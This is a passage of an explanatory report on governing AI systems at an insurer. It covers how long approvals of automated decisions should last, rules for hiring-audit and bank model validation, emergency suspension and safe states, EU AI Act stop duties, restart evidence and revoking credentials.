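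According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the exemption applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell more copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change after the cut-off ends the exemption, and the supplier must then comply in full, including by completing the conformity assessment.

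It isn't always clear which design changes are significant. For systems that score people's creditworthiness, the European Commission's draft refers to the bank capital rules' definition of a material change. Suppliers of hiring tools have no equivalent definition to use.

The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a change would make it more accurate or fairer. Suppliers of tools built on language models may not be able to keep a design unchanged for long, because model companies retire old versions. A hiring tool sold in November 2027 could well need a new model by 2029. Its supplier would then have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change to the design.

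An insurer that introduces stricter internal rules would do better to copy the clause for public authorities and set a date by which every system it already uses must comply. An open-ended exemption for those systems could leave the least tested ones in use the longest.

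## How long an approval should last

Most rules for ending an approval depend on a person or a program noticing a change, but a time limit works even when nobody notices. If a new estimate sits unread in a clerk's inbox, or a supplier alters a model without announcing it, the approval still ends on its expiry date, and whoever renews it has to look at the facts again. The time limit therefore caps how long an undetected change can do harm.

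A time limit also ends approvals that are still sound. An insurer that detects most changes by other means can reasonably set longer limits than one that detects few.

### Three kinds of limit

| Limit | Example at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Every payment approval ends after 12 hours | Treats a $900 payment and a $4,800 payment alike |
| Limit that depends on conditions | An approval ends sooner if the amount is close to $5,000 and has been changing quickly | Someone has to measure the distance and the pace |
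| No time limit, only event triggers | An approval lasts until a fact on its list changes | A change that nobody records never ends it |

Shraga and colleagues compared approvals with and without time limits in a simulated sensor network. With no time limit, 24.0% of initially correct approvals were wrong eight simulator steps later. With a limit that depended on conditions, none were, and the network performed just as well, with an average score of −960 either way (higher is better). A fixed deadline, which rejected every approval beyond a certain age, lowered the score to −1,200. They report only one deadline, and a longer one might have lowered the score less. The version without a time limit also had no event triggers, so an organisation with good triggers should have fewer stale approvals.

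### Limits on decision approvals

A fixed deadline assumes that older approvals are less reliable. In Shraga and colleagues' simulations, the share of verdicts that had changed after eight steps ranged from 5.3% in a job dispatcher to 48.4% in the sensor network. (These figures include refusals that would now be approvals, so they aren't comparable with the 24.0%.)

The effect of time also varied between systems. In the sensor network and one other system, nearly half the verdicts had changed after one step, and that share stayed about the same with more steps. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. Age was therefore a useful guide to an approval's reliability in the marketplace, but of little use in the sensor network.

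Their alternative estimates how long each approval will stay valid:

steps allowed = distance to the limit ÷ average recent change per step

In the sensor network, the limit is a packet loss of 0.10, or 10% of messages lost. Suppose the current reading is 0.06 and has recently moved by 0.008 per step. The reading is 0.04 from the limit, so the approval lasts 0.04 ÷ 0.008 = 5 steps. If the software tries to use the approval after eight steps, the rule blocks it and a fallback action runs instead. At a reading of 0.09 and the same rate of change, the approval would last only one step.

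The rule also has a fixed maximum, because a reading that happened to stand still would otherwise give an approval an almost unlimited life.

With this rule, no more than 1.8% of approvals went out of date in any of the five systems. But that figure covers only the approvals the rule allowed, so a rule that refused nearly everything would also score well. Shraga and colleagues measured the effect of the extra refusals only in the sensor network. They used an exact checker as the approver. When they had four language models approve actions in that network instead, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approvals were wrong by the time of use. Some of those were probably wrong from the start, which a time limit can't correct.

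The rule fails when a change is sudden. If packet loss jumps from 0.06 to 0.11 in one step, it crosses the limit while the approval still has four steps to run. The average also reacts slowly, since each new movement counts for only 10% of it. After that jump, the estimated pace would rise only from 0.008 to 0.0122 per step.

For an insurer, the rule suits amounts that change gradually, such as a repair bill in a foreign currency. If the bill is worth $4,800 today, the officer's limit is $5,000 and the dollar value has been moving by about $40 a day, the approval should last five days at most. The rule doesn't suit repair estimates, which can stay at $4,800 for a week and then jump to $7,200.

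#### A calculation for office work

When facts change in jumps, the insurer can work from how often they change. Suppose that on any day, the facts behind 2% of pending approvals change in a way that matters. After t days, the share still unchanged is 0.98 to the power t. If the insurer will tolerate changed facts behind 5% of the approvals that reach the deadline, the limit is

t = ln(0.95) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 2.5 days

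Dividing 5% by 2% gives nearly the same answer and is accurate enough for small percentages. If an approved payment sat in a queue for three weeks, there would be about a 35% chance that the facts behind it had changed.

| Approvals whose facts change each day | Limit for a 5% tolerance | Limit for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 days | 2 days |
| 2% | 2.5 days | 12 hours |
| 10% | 12 hours | 2 hours |

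The check at dispatch will detect some of these changes, so the time limit is needed only for the rest. If the software detects nine changes in ten, the undetected ones affect 0.2% of approvals a day, and a 5% tolerance allows a time limit of about 25 days. An insurer can therefore set longer limits if it records new documents promptly.

To find the rate, the insurer can have officers recheck a random sample of pending files one day after approval and contact the repair shop or claimant where the file might be incomplete. A small sample isn't enough, because if 4 files in 200 have changed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which puts the limit anywhere from 10 days to 1 day. If 40 files in 2,000 have changed, the limit is roughly 2 to 3.5 days. The rate may also differ between kinds of claim, because a repair shop often finds more damage once it takes a car apart.

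Some approvals, such as the one for the $4,800 payment, will end earlier anyway because the fraud screening behind them expires first.

#### Standing approvals

A standing approval needs a limit on the number of actions as well as on time. Suppose the assistant makes 20 towing refunds a day, each under $100. If the head of claims' approval lasts six months, or about 125 working days, an undetected fault could cost up to $250,000. If the insurer wants a review before the possible loss reaches $20,000, the approval should end after 200 refunds, which would take two weeks. The head of claims could then check a sample of the refunds and renew the approval.

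The software's login credentials have lifetimes of their own, and renewing one of those should not renew the approval.

### Set intervals for system approvals

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fixed interval for auditing software that scores or ranks job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of Hispanic women and the highest rate for any group is 50%, the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

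The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), prohibit an employer from using a tool if its latest audit is more than a year old. The year runs from the audit, not from the day the employer started using the tool. In one of the rules' examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months based on an audit that is now ten months old, so it can use the tool for only two more months without a new audit.

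The rules also require better evidence over time. An employer can use test data for its first audit, but not for later ones once it has enough records from its own use of the tool. The insurer's committee could copy this by granting a short first approval based on closed claims and renewing it only on the results of live claims.

However, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces the law, explains that the law doesn't require an employer to do anything about an audit's results. So under this law an employer can keep using a tool that did poorly in an audit last month, but can't use one whose last audit was 13 months ago, even if it did well. Laws against discrimination still apply. The rules don't mention new versions, so if a supplier replaced the model the day after an audit, an employer might argue that the audit was still valid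 for the rest of the year.

The law remains in force. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (November 2026) lists it among the laws that the department enforces and describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller had found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the department's compliance reviews were inaccurate. A fixed date makes a late audit easy to prove, but someone still has to check for one.

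Following the city's calendar may not be enough for employers elsewhere. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists a Connecticut law on automated employment decisions that took effect in October 2026, and Colorado and California rules that start on 1 January 2027.

An interval set by law can also vary with risk. US law requires an on-site examination of each national bank, generally every 12 months. Wellman (2025), in *OCC Bulletins And Proposed Rules Provide Relief For Community Banks*, notes that certain small banks with plenty of capital are examined every 18 months instead. These examinations cover the whole bank and don't set an expiry date for its AI systems, but an insurer could likewise approve its safer systems for longer.

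### Judgement instead of a calendar

US bank regulators have moved away from set review intervals for the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies replaced the expected annual review of a bank's policies with general principles, and suggests that banks reconsider their fixed cycles for validating models. Some of those cycles may have come from a strict reading of the old guidance. The OCC, which supervises national banks, notes in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it had already told smaller banks that the guidance did not require yearly validation.

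Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, the available data, and how often and how much the model changes. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, then monitors whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients or markets change. The bank also considers further analysis before using the model for something new.

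The case for this approach is that it directs effort to where the risk is. A bank that reviews 300 models yearly has to average more than one every working day, including unchanged models that affect little. Reviewers working at that pace may miss a fault in a high-risk model.

The drawback of an approval with no fixed end date is that the team never faces a deadline for reviewing its model. A team that is busy, or that expects bad news, can always find a reason to wait until next quarter. The Federal Reserve's guidance is also unenforceable by design. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, although they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices.

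The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are new and changing quickly, so SR 26-2 offers no official support for approving a language-model assistant without an end date. In November 2026, the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners that covers such systems but creates no new requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that, according to the framework, validation at one point in time may not be enough when a system's outputs vary, or when updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour.

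A bank that built its own credit model decides when to change it, so it can tie reviews to changes and miss very little. If an insurer uses an assistant from a supplier, the supplier can change it without telling the insurer. The insurer should therefore use event triggers to start a review early and set a maximum term for the approval in case the triggers fail.

The OCC's framework lists factors for judging an AI system's risk, including how serious its decisions are, whether anyone can reverse them and how much it does alone. The insurer could use these to set its terms:

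| Use | First term | Later terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the staff handbook | 1 year | 2 years | Staff can check the answer, and errors cost little |
| Drafting motor claim letters | 3 months | 1 year | An officer checks each draft, but errors affect claimants |
| Paying claims that no officer sees | 1 month | 3 months | Nobody checks the payment, and the money may be hard to recover |

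These terms are starting points for the insurer to adjust once it has measured how quickly each system gets worse. Many approvals will end early because the supplier retires the model.

### Measuring how fast accuracy falls

Research such as *ProbeID* on hosted models and tools gives some idea of how often an approved system's parts change. But an insurer can't tell from the number of changes how much accuracy it would lose, so it has to measure that on its own claims.

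Accuracy can fall even if the supplier changes nothing, because the claims change. New car models have different parts, repair prices rise and shops adopt new forms. Running the same closed claims every month detects changes in the model, but it would miss these changes because it includes no new claims. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls comparing a model's output with what later happened "outcomes analysis". For this, the insurer would compare drafts with final settlement amounts, including any appeals.

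The committee can then calculate the interval with the same division that Shraga and colleagues use. Suppose the assistant was right on 94% of claims when the committee approved it, and the committee will accept no less than 92%. If accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points a month, the approval should last no longer than 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 months.

A decline this slow takes many months to measure. If officers mark 400 fresh claims a month, each month's result has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so one bad month is weak evidence of a decline. After 12 monthly samples, the insurer can estimate a steady monthly loss to within about 0.2 points. If it measures a loss of 0.25 points a month, the true loss could be as high as 0.45, which would shorten the interval from eight months to a little over four. The insurer knows least about the rate of decline when a system is new, which is another reason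 to keep the first terms short. A hailstorm or a new fraud scheme can also lower accuracy much faster than the trend suggests.

### What happens when an approval expires

Shraga and colleagues argue that every expiring approval needs a fallback suited to its circumstances, because doing nothing isn't always safe. For example, a claimant whose payment stops may be unable to get to work.

When approval of a single payment expires, the claim should go back to an officer. The software must not treat the claim as refused, or send the claimant a refusal because a queue was slow. The officer can start from a list of what has changed since the first approval, and often needs less than the original ten minutes.

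When a system approval expires, the insurer has three options.

**Stopping the system** is the right response when the insurer has evidence of a fault or when the work can wait. New York City requires this for hiring tools without a current audit.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends that banks check whether they could keep critical operations running without their AI systems. Before the insurer relies on manual work as a fallback, it should calculate how many staff it would need. If officers take 10 minutes to check a draft and 30 to write a letter themselves, handling 400 claims a day manually would take an extra 133 hours of work each day, or about 18 more people. If the insurer has reassigned those people, it can't process all its claims manually, though it may be able to handle the most urgent.

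An approval can continue with limits. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows something similar when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. The bank considers the model's known limitations, informs the people affected, and restricts the model's use or monitors it more closely. The insurer could let the assistant keep drafting letters for claims under $1,000 with printed estimates, and have officers write the rest.

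Limited use can easily become a way of never finishing the review. The committee should allow one extension, for perhaps 30 days, and only if the latest tests found no fault. The system should stop when the extension ends. Someone other than the system's owner should grant the extension, since the owner has the most to gain from delay.

Most problems with expiry can be avoided if the review starts early. Testing and releasing a new model version takes about 42 days, so a reminder a week before expiry comes too late. A reminder at 90 days leaves time to repair a fault and test again. Renewal should also require new evidence. If the owner can renew by pressing a button, the approval will be extended every year without anyone examining the system.

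### Keeping approvals from lapsing together

If many approvals start at the same time and last equally long, they will all need review at once. Suppose the committee clears a backlog by approving 60 systems in January, each for a year. If each review takes three days, the committee will have 180 days of work the next January, and it will probably either rush the reviews or extend all the approvals.

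The insurer can avoid this by giving some systems a shorter first term. If five approvals expire each month, the reviews take 15 days a month. The riskiest systems should get the earliest expiry dates, and no system should get more than the maximum term just to spread out the reviews.

This plan can fail when several systems rely on the same evidence. If 12 systems rely on one test of the fraud score and that test is valid until 1 March, all 12 approvals end by then, even if the committee chose later dates. The insurer should use the dependency list to find shared tests, repeat them well before they expire, and then update each approval that relies on them.

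Many payment approvals can also expire at once. If the bank's payment service fails on a Friday evening and returns on Monday morning, 400 approvals might expire over the weekend, and reviewing them all in full would take 67 hours. The software can first repeat its automated checks, including the fraud screening. If the facts behind 5% of the payments have changed, officers review those 20 in full, which takes 3.3 hours. An officer can then check a sample of the other 380 and, if it contains no errors, renew them together. The new approval record should state that the officer saw only a sample.

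## Suspending a system in an emergency

The insurer can prepare for an expiry date months ahead, but a fault may come without warning, and the assistant keeps paying claims while people work out what is wrong.

Suppose that claims pour in after a hailstorm and the assistant sends 120 payments an hour. At 10:00, a faulty update to the payment adapter starts to garble account numbers. A clerk notices at 10:30, and the payments stop at 10:35. By then the number of payments made is

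120 ÷ 60 × (30 + 5) = 70

Another 40 approved payments are waiting in the queue. If the stop only keeps new payments from joining it, these 40 will still go out. A check just before each payment is sent would hold them. Recovering the 70 already sent is a separate task and may fail.

| Situation | Payments made |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes to notice, 5 to stop, no check at dispatch | 110 |
| The same, with a check at dispatch | 70 |
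| With the check, but 20 minutes more to get permission to stop | 110 |
| With the check, 10 minutes to notice and 5 to stop | 30 |
| With the check, and an automatic stop after 5 minutes | 10 |

Waiting 20 minutes for permission does as much damage here as having no check at dispatch. Most of the delay comes before anyone notices the problem, so the insurer would gain most by noticing it sooner.

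### The signal

The first sign of trouble may be a claimant's complaint, a call from the bank or an error message, but it helps only if it reaches someone who knows how to respond.

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in trading software that didn't use AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the resulting error, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

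Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the same fault there. They had no rule for when to disconnect the system from the market. The insurer's rule should be to stop payments first and look for the cause afterwards.

### Automatic stops

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, is a useful model for automatic stops. The SEC adopted it in 2010. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, orders of the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

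Under this rule, a limit must be able to stop an order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent the orders. Knight's main monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The insurer can set similar limits on its payment adapter, such as a maximum total per hour. It can also compare the number of approvals entering the adapter with the number of payments leaving it. Knight made no such comparison for its orders. A hailstorm won't cause a false alarm in this comparison, because it raises both numbers together.

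Neither control would catch garbled account numbers, because the amounts and the count would be right. The insurer could instead suspend the system when the bank rejects too many payments. Suppose the bank normally rejects 1% of payments immediately, or 1.2 an hour, and the garbling raises this to 20%, or 24 an hour. The other payments reach strangers.

| Stop after | False alarms, in eight-hour days | Average time to detect the fault |
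|---|---|---|
| 5 rejections in an hour | One every 17 working days | 12.5 minutes |
| 7 rejections in an hour | One in about two years | 17.5 minutes |

The higher threshold lets about 10 more payments go out when the fault occurs. The lower one causes many more false alarms, and if each takes half an hour to clear, 60 payments go out late. Most claimants can wait half an hour, so the lower threshold is probably better for payments. It would be a poor choice if staff got so used to false alarms that they restarted the system without checking it.

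If stopping the system could hurt someone, a program should alert a trained person or switch to a prepared fallback instead of cutting the service off.

### Who may stop and who may restart

Any claims officer should be able to stop payments without asking a manager. Stopping them by mistake delays some claimants' money, but when the officer is right to stop them, two more payments go out for every minute spent finding a manager.

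Once the payments have stopped, there is time to decide carefully whether to restart the system. Whoever decides has to know what went wrong and whether the repair works, and the officer who saw the first bad payment may not know this. The system's owner also has a reason to assume the problem is fixed, because the queue is growing and people are complaining. Restarting should therefore require permission from the authority that approved the system. At the insurer, that is the risk committee or someone it has named in advance.

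At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, the committee that restricts driving acts faster than the board that decides on recalls. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety agency, shows that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. If the restriction had needed the board's decision, the cars could have stayed on freeways for almost three more weeks.

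If the system is easy to stop, someone may stop payments out of spite, or an attacker may fake a fault to hold up the insurer's business. The software should record who stopped the system and why, and a manager should review the stop within an hour. If the manager fails to appear, the system must stay stopped until someone decides to restart it. Officers shouldn't face blame for an honest false alarm, or they will wait until they are certain before stopping the system.

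Outsiders may also have the power to stop a system. Støyva's *Tilsyn stengte KI-system hos dansk politis e-tjeneste* (2026) describes how a supervisory body shut down an AI system at Denmark's police intelligence service after security problems came to light. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials direct a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and that require the company to answer their calls within 30 seconds. An insurer could give its bank a telephone number that always reaches someone able to stop payments.

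### How much to stop

A suspension can cover one type of action, one group of customers or the whole system. California's regulator imposed a partial suspension on Cruise, another driverless taxi company, in October 2023.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck and trapped a pedestrian whom a hit-and-run driver had thrown into its path. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, on grounds that included unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives no end date for the suspension and leaves Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force.

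KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the DMV faulted Cruise for not disclosing full details of the collision. *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that Cruise disputed this, saying it had shared the material promptly. The company had five days to appeal, but responded by halting its robotaxis across the United States.

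On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after further incidents in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

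A partial stop is possible only if the system can separate what has to stop from what may continue. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. According to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*, Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

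The insurer therefore needs separate switches before an emergency, and should test them:

| Fault | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter garbles account numbers | All payments through it, including towing refunds | Drafting letters |
| The assistant misreads handwritten estimates | Claims with handwritten estimates | Claims with printed estimates |
| Claimants' details reach outsiders, and nobody knows how | The whole assistant | Officers' manual work |

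If the cause is unknown, it is safer to stop more of the system than may be necessary and switch parts back on as the cause becomes clear. Someone should save the logs and the faulty software before engineers repair anything. Otherwise, the insurer may not be able to work out which payments the fault affected or convince a regulator that its account is complete.

### Safe states

A safe state is the condition in which a system does the least harm after it stops doing its normal work. For a payment to a stranger's account, doing nothing is safe. For many other uses it isn't:

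- Welfare benefits: if an agency suspends the software that recalculates benefits, it should keep paying the last amount that a person confirmed. An overpayment is easier to put right than a missed rent payment.
- Patients: a hospital that switches off AI-set alarms needs to return to fixed thresholds that staff have already tested. There may be more false alarms, but the ward still has alarms.
- Job applicants: applications should wait for a recruiter. A stopped ranking tool must not leave them marked as rejected.
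- Vehicles: a moving car has to reach a place where it can stop without blocking traffic or trapping anyone.

Even for one car, the safe state depends on the road. Waymo recalled software because, on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Stopping was the safe response there, but it may not be at a busy junction. According to evidence quoted in a California State Assembly document, reported unplanned stops by driverless cars in San Francisco clustered downtown, at intersections, on bus and bicycle routes, and on the 12% of streets with more than 68% of severe or fatal crashes. The pattern may partly reflect where the cars drove and where people were around to report them, but a car that stops whenever it is unsure will often stop in front of a bus or a fire engine.

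When emergency officials order a fleet to leave an area, the cars have to keep driving, so a single command that made every car brake would not carry out the order. Many cars stopping at once can also cause a problem that one car would not. CBS News mentions robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Designers should therefore test a stop on the whole fleet, or on a full day's claims, as well as on a single case.

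### Work in the queue

The insurer's stop should withdraw any approval requests open on officers' screens and hold the 40 queued payments rather than delete them, because the claimants are still owed the money. Someone also has to ask the bank about any payment request it hasn't answered.

Some work will be half done when a system is suspended. A claimant may already have a letter promising payment today, so officers need a list of letters sent for payments that did not go out. The software should also hold any unsent letter that goes with a held payment.

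At 120 payments an hour, the backlog grows by 480 payments in four hours, and many approvals will have expired or become stale by the time the adapter works again. A restart must not release all the waiting payments at once, and each payment must still pass its check at dispatch.

### The replacement service and the people to tell

Officers can make urgent payments through the bank's own website, with one person entering the details and another checking them. If each payment takes both people five minutes, six people can make 36 payments an hour, less than a third of the normal number. The insurer therefore needs to decide whom to pay first, perhaps starting with claimants who have no car to get to work.

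The supplier may also withdraw a model in which the insurer has found no fault. Lee's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, written after the order to Anthropic, gives the example of a traveller checking a suspicious bank transaction. The assistant stops halfway through the identity check because its model is no longer available. A second model can be a good fallback, but only if it has already been tested and approved. Otherwise, the bank should pass the customer to a person, along with the details already collected.

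The first people to tell are those who can still limit the damage. The insurer should start with the bank, which may be able to hold some of the 70 payments, and then tell the officers, who might otherwise keep approving new ones. It should tell the adapter's supplier next, because other customers may have the same fault. It should also tell claimants that their payment is late and when they will hear more, making clear that this is not a refusal.

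### Duties to stop under the EU AI Act

For high-risk uses, which don't include motor claims, the EU AI Act makes some of these steps compulsory.

| Article | Who | Duty or power | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it, with a stop button or similar procedure, and bring it to a halt in a safe state | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
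| 20 | Provider | On reason to think the system breaks the Act, immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | The same |
| 26 | Deployer | On reason to think that use under the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | The same |
| 79 | National authority | Evaluate a suspect system, order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and restrict or ban the system if the operator doesn't act | 2 August 2026 |

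Authorities already have the powers in Article 79, but until the high-risk requirements start, they can use those powers mainly against breaches of rules in force, such as the Act's bans.

Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a deployer needs only "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk before suspending it. Deployers must also give the people who oversee a system the necessary authority. A stop button that officers can press only with a manager's consent would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

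The duty to suspend covers dangers that arise when staff follow the provider's instructions. If staff ignore those instructions, the company is breaking a separate duty to follow them and should stop for that reason.

The Act treats insurers and banks as having fulfilled their duty to monitor a high-risk system if they comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The clause mentions only monitoring, so an insurer would be unwise to assume that it also removes the duty to suspend.

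Under the Act, a "withdrawal" only keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling systems that customers already have counts as a "recall". An insurer whose supplier announces a withdrawal should therefore ask whether it must switch off its own copy.

The deployer must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

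### Evidence for a restart

Waymo's restart in June 2026 shows how hard it is to know whether a repair has worked. The company began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. According to its recall report, the update helped the cars recognise construction zones better and made them slow down when they might be in one.

The incidents started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The DMV imposed its ban two days later. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, while it was still working on a remedy. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

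Eleven incidents in under six weeks is a low rate for a company that was providing over half a million trips a week. Ordinary driving could easily fail to reveal such a fault, so a test before a restart has to recreate the situation that caused the suspension, many times and with variations. The DMV's ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

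A repair can also be too narrow. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The much larger loss came ten months later.

Before the insurer's committee allows payments to restart, it should have:

1. A demonstration that engineers can reproduce the garbled account numbers with the faulty adapter, and can't with the repaired one.
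2. Tests for related faults, such as garbled names or amounts, and for other adapters that use the same code.
3. A comparison of every payment since the update with its approval, because the fault may have started before 10:00.
4. An explanation of why nobody noticed for 30 minutes, and a new alert that would have caught the fault sooner.

Going back to the previous adapter may be quicker than repairing the new one. OpenAI similarly returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. But Knight made its losses worse by removing new code under pressure, so the insurer should first test the old adapter by sending a few small payments to its own accounts.

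Even good tests leave some doubt. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it takes 3,000 payments without an error to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. At 120 payments an hour, that takes 25 hours. The insurer could restart with small payments and have the bank confirm who owns each account before the money leaves. It can drop this extra check after 3,000 correct payments, and until then any officer can still stop the payments again.

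## Revoking credentials

An officer stops payments with a switch in the insurer's own software, which the bank can't see. The bank accepts any request with a valid credential, meaning data that proves who is asking and what they may do. If an engineer has left a second copy of the payment adapter running on a test machine with the same credential, payments from that copy would still go through after the stop. They would also go through if the risk committee withdrew the system approval and recorded this only in its minutes. The insurer therefore has to revoke the credentials too, so that the bank and every other connected service refuse them.

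### The assistant's credentials

The claims assistant and its adapter would hold several kinds of credential:

| Credential | How it works | Use at the insurer | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | A program attaches it to each request | Reading claim files | Often after about an hour |
| Refresh token | A program exchanges it for a new access token | Staying connected to the claims database | After a long period, or when someone revokes it |
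| API key | A fixed password for a program | Sending requests to the model's supplier | Often only when someone deletes it |
| Certificate | A signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key | Proving to the bank that the adapter belongs to the insurer | On a date written in the file |
| Delegated right | A person lets a program act for them in another service | Sending letters from an officer's mailbox | When the person or an administrator withdraws it |

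Access and refresh tokens are part of OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service without having anyone's password. An authorization server issues the tokens. The service that receives a request, such as the claims database, accepts or rejects the token.

The insurer should always revoke the assistant's refresh token. If it revokes only the access token, the assistant may be able to use the refresh token to get another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program asks the server to cancel a token. When the server cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens based on the same permission, if it can cancel access tokens. But when it cancels an access token, it may leave the refresh token working.

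### How a service learns to refuse

Some access tokens contain their permissions, their expiry time and the authorization server's digital signature, so a service can check them without contacting that server. This is fast, and it works even when the authorization server is down. But these checks don't detect revocation, so the service accepts a revoked token until it expires.

Other tokens are only reference numbers, and the service has to look up what each one permits on the authorization server. It can therefore reject a revoked token at the next request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this lookup, and the response mainly shows whether the token is active. A service may save the response to reduce traffic, but it will then accept a revoked token until the saved response expires. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn off saving.

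Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, doesn't support either of these OAuth standards. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Microsoft considers querying the authorization server for every request too resource-intensive. The insurer's assistant makes only 120 payments an hour, so the insurer could easily handle the load of one query every 30 seconds. If the bank doesn't offer this check, the insurer can run it in its own adapter. Only the adapter would then hold the bank's credential, and the assistant would use a token for the adapter.

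Event signals are a compromise between the two designs. The service checks tokens itself, but the issuer sends it a message when something important changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of message, including one for a revoked session and one for a change to a token's contents, such as the user's role. A message can include the time of the revocation, which would help the insurer find any actions the service accepted between the revocation and the message's arrival.

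This profile is one of three standards for sharing security events that the OpenID Foundation (2025) finalized in September 2025. In July 2026, the foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) set minimum features for services that exchange these messages. It doesn't require every service to support every use, so the insurer should ask each supplier which messages its service acts on.

### Delays at a large provider

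Microsoft uses event signals for several office services. Its *Continuous access evaluation* describes possible delays of up to 15 minutes after a critical event, such as an administrator disabling an account. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, although some policy updates arrive within two hours. If the insurer removed the assistant from a group to cut off its access, the change might not take effect until the next day. Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions when such a change is urgent.

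Insinuator measured the actual delays by sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the tokens. Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Insinuator took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these figures are rough.

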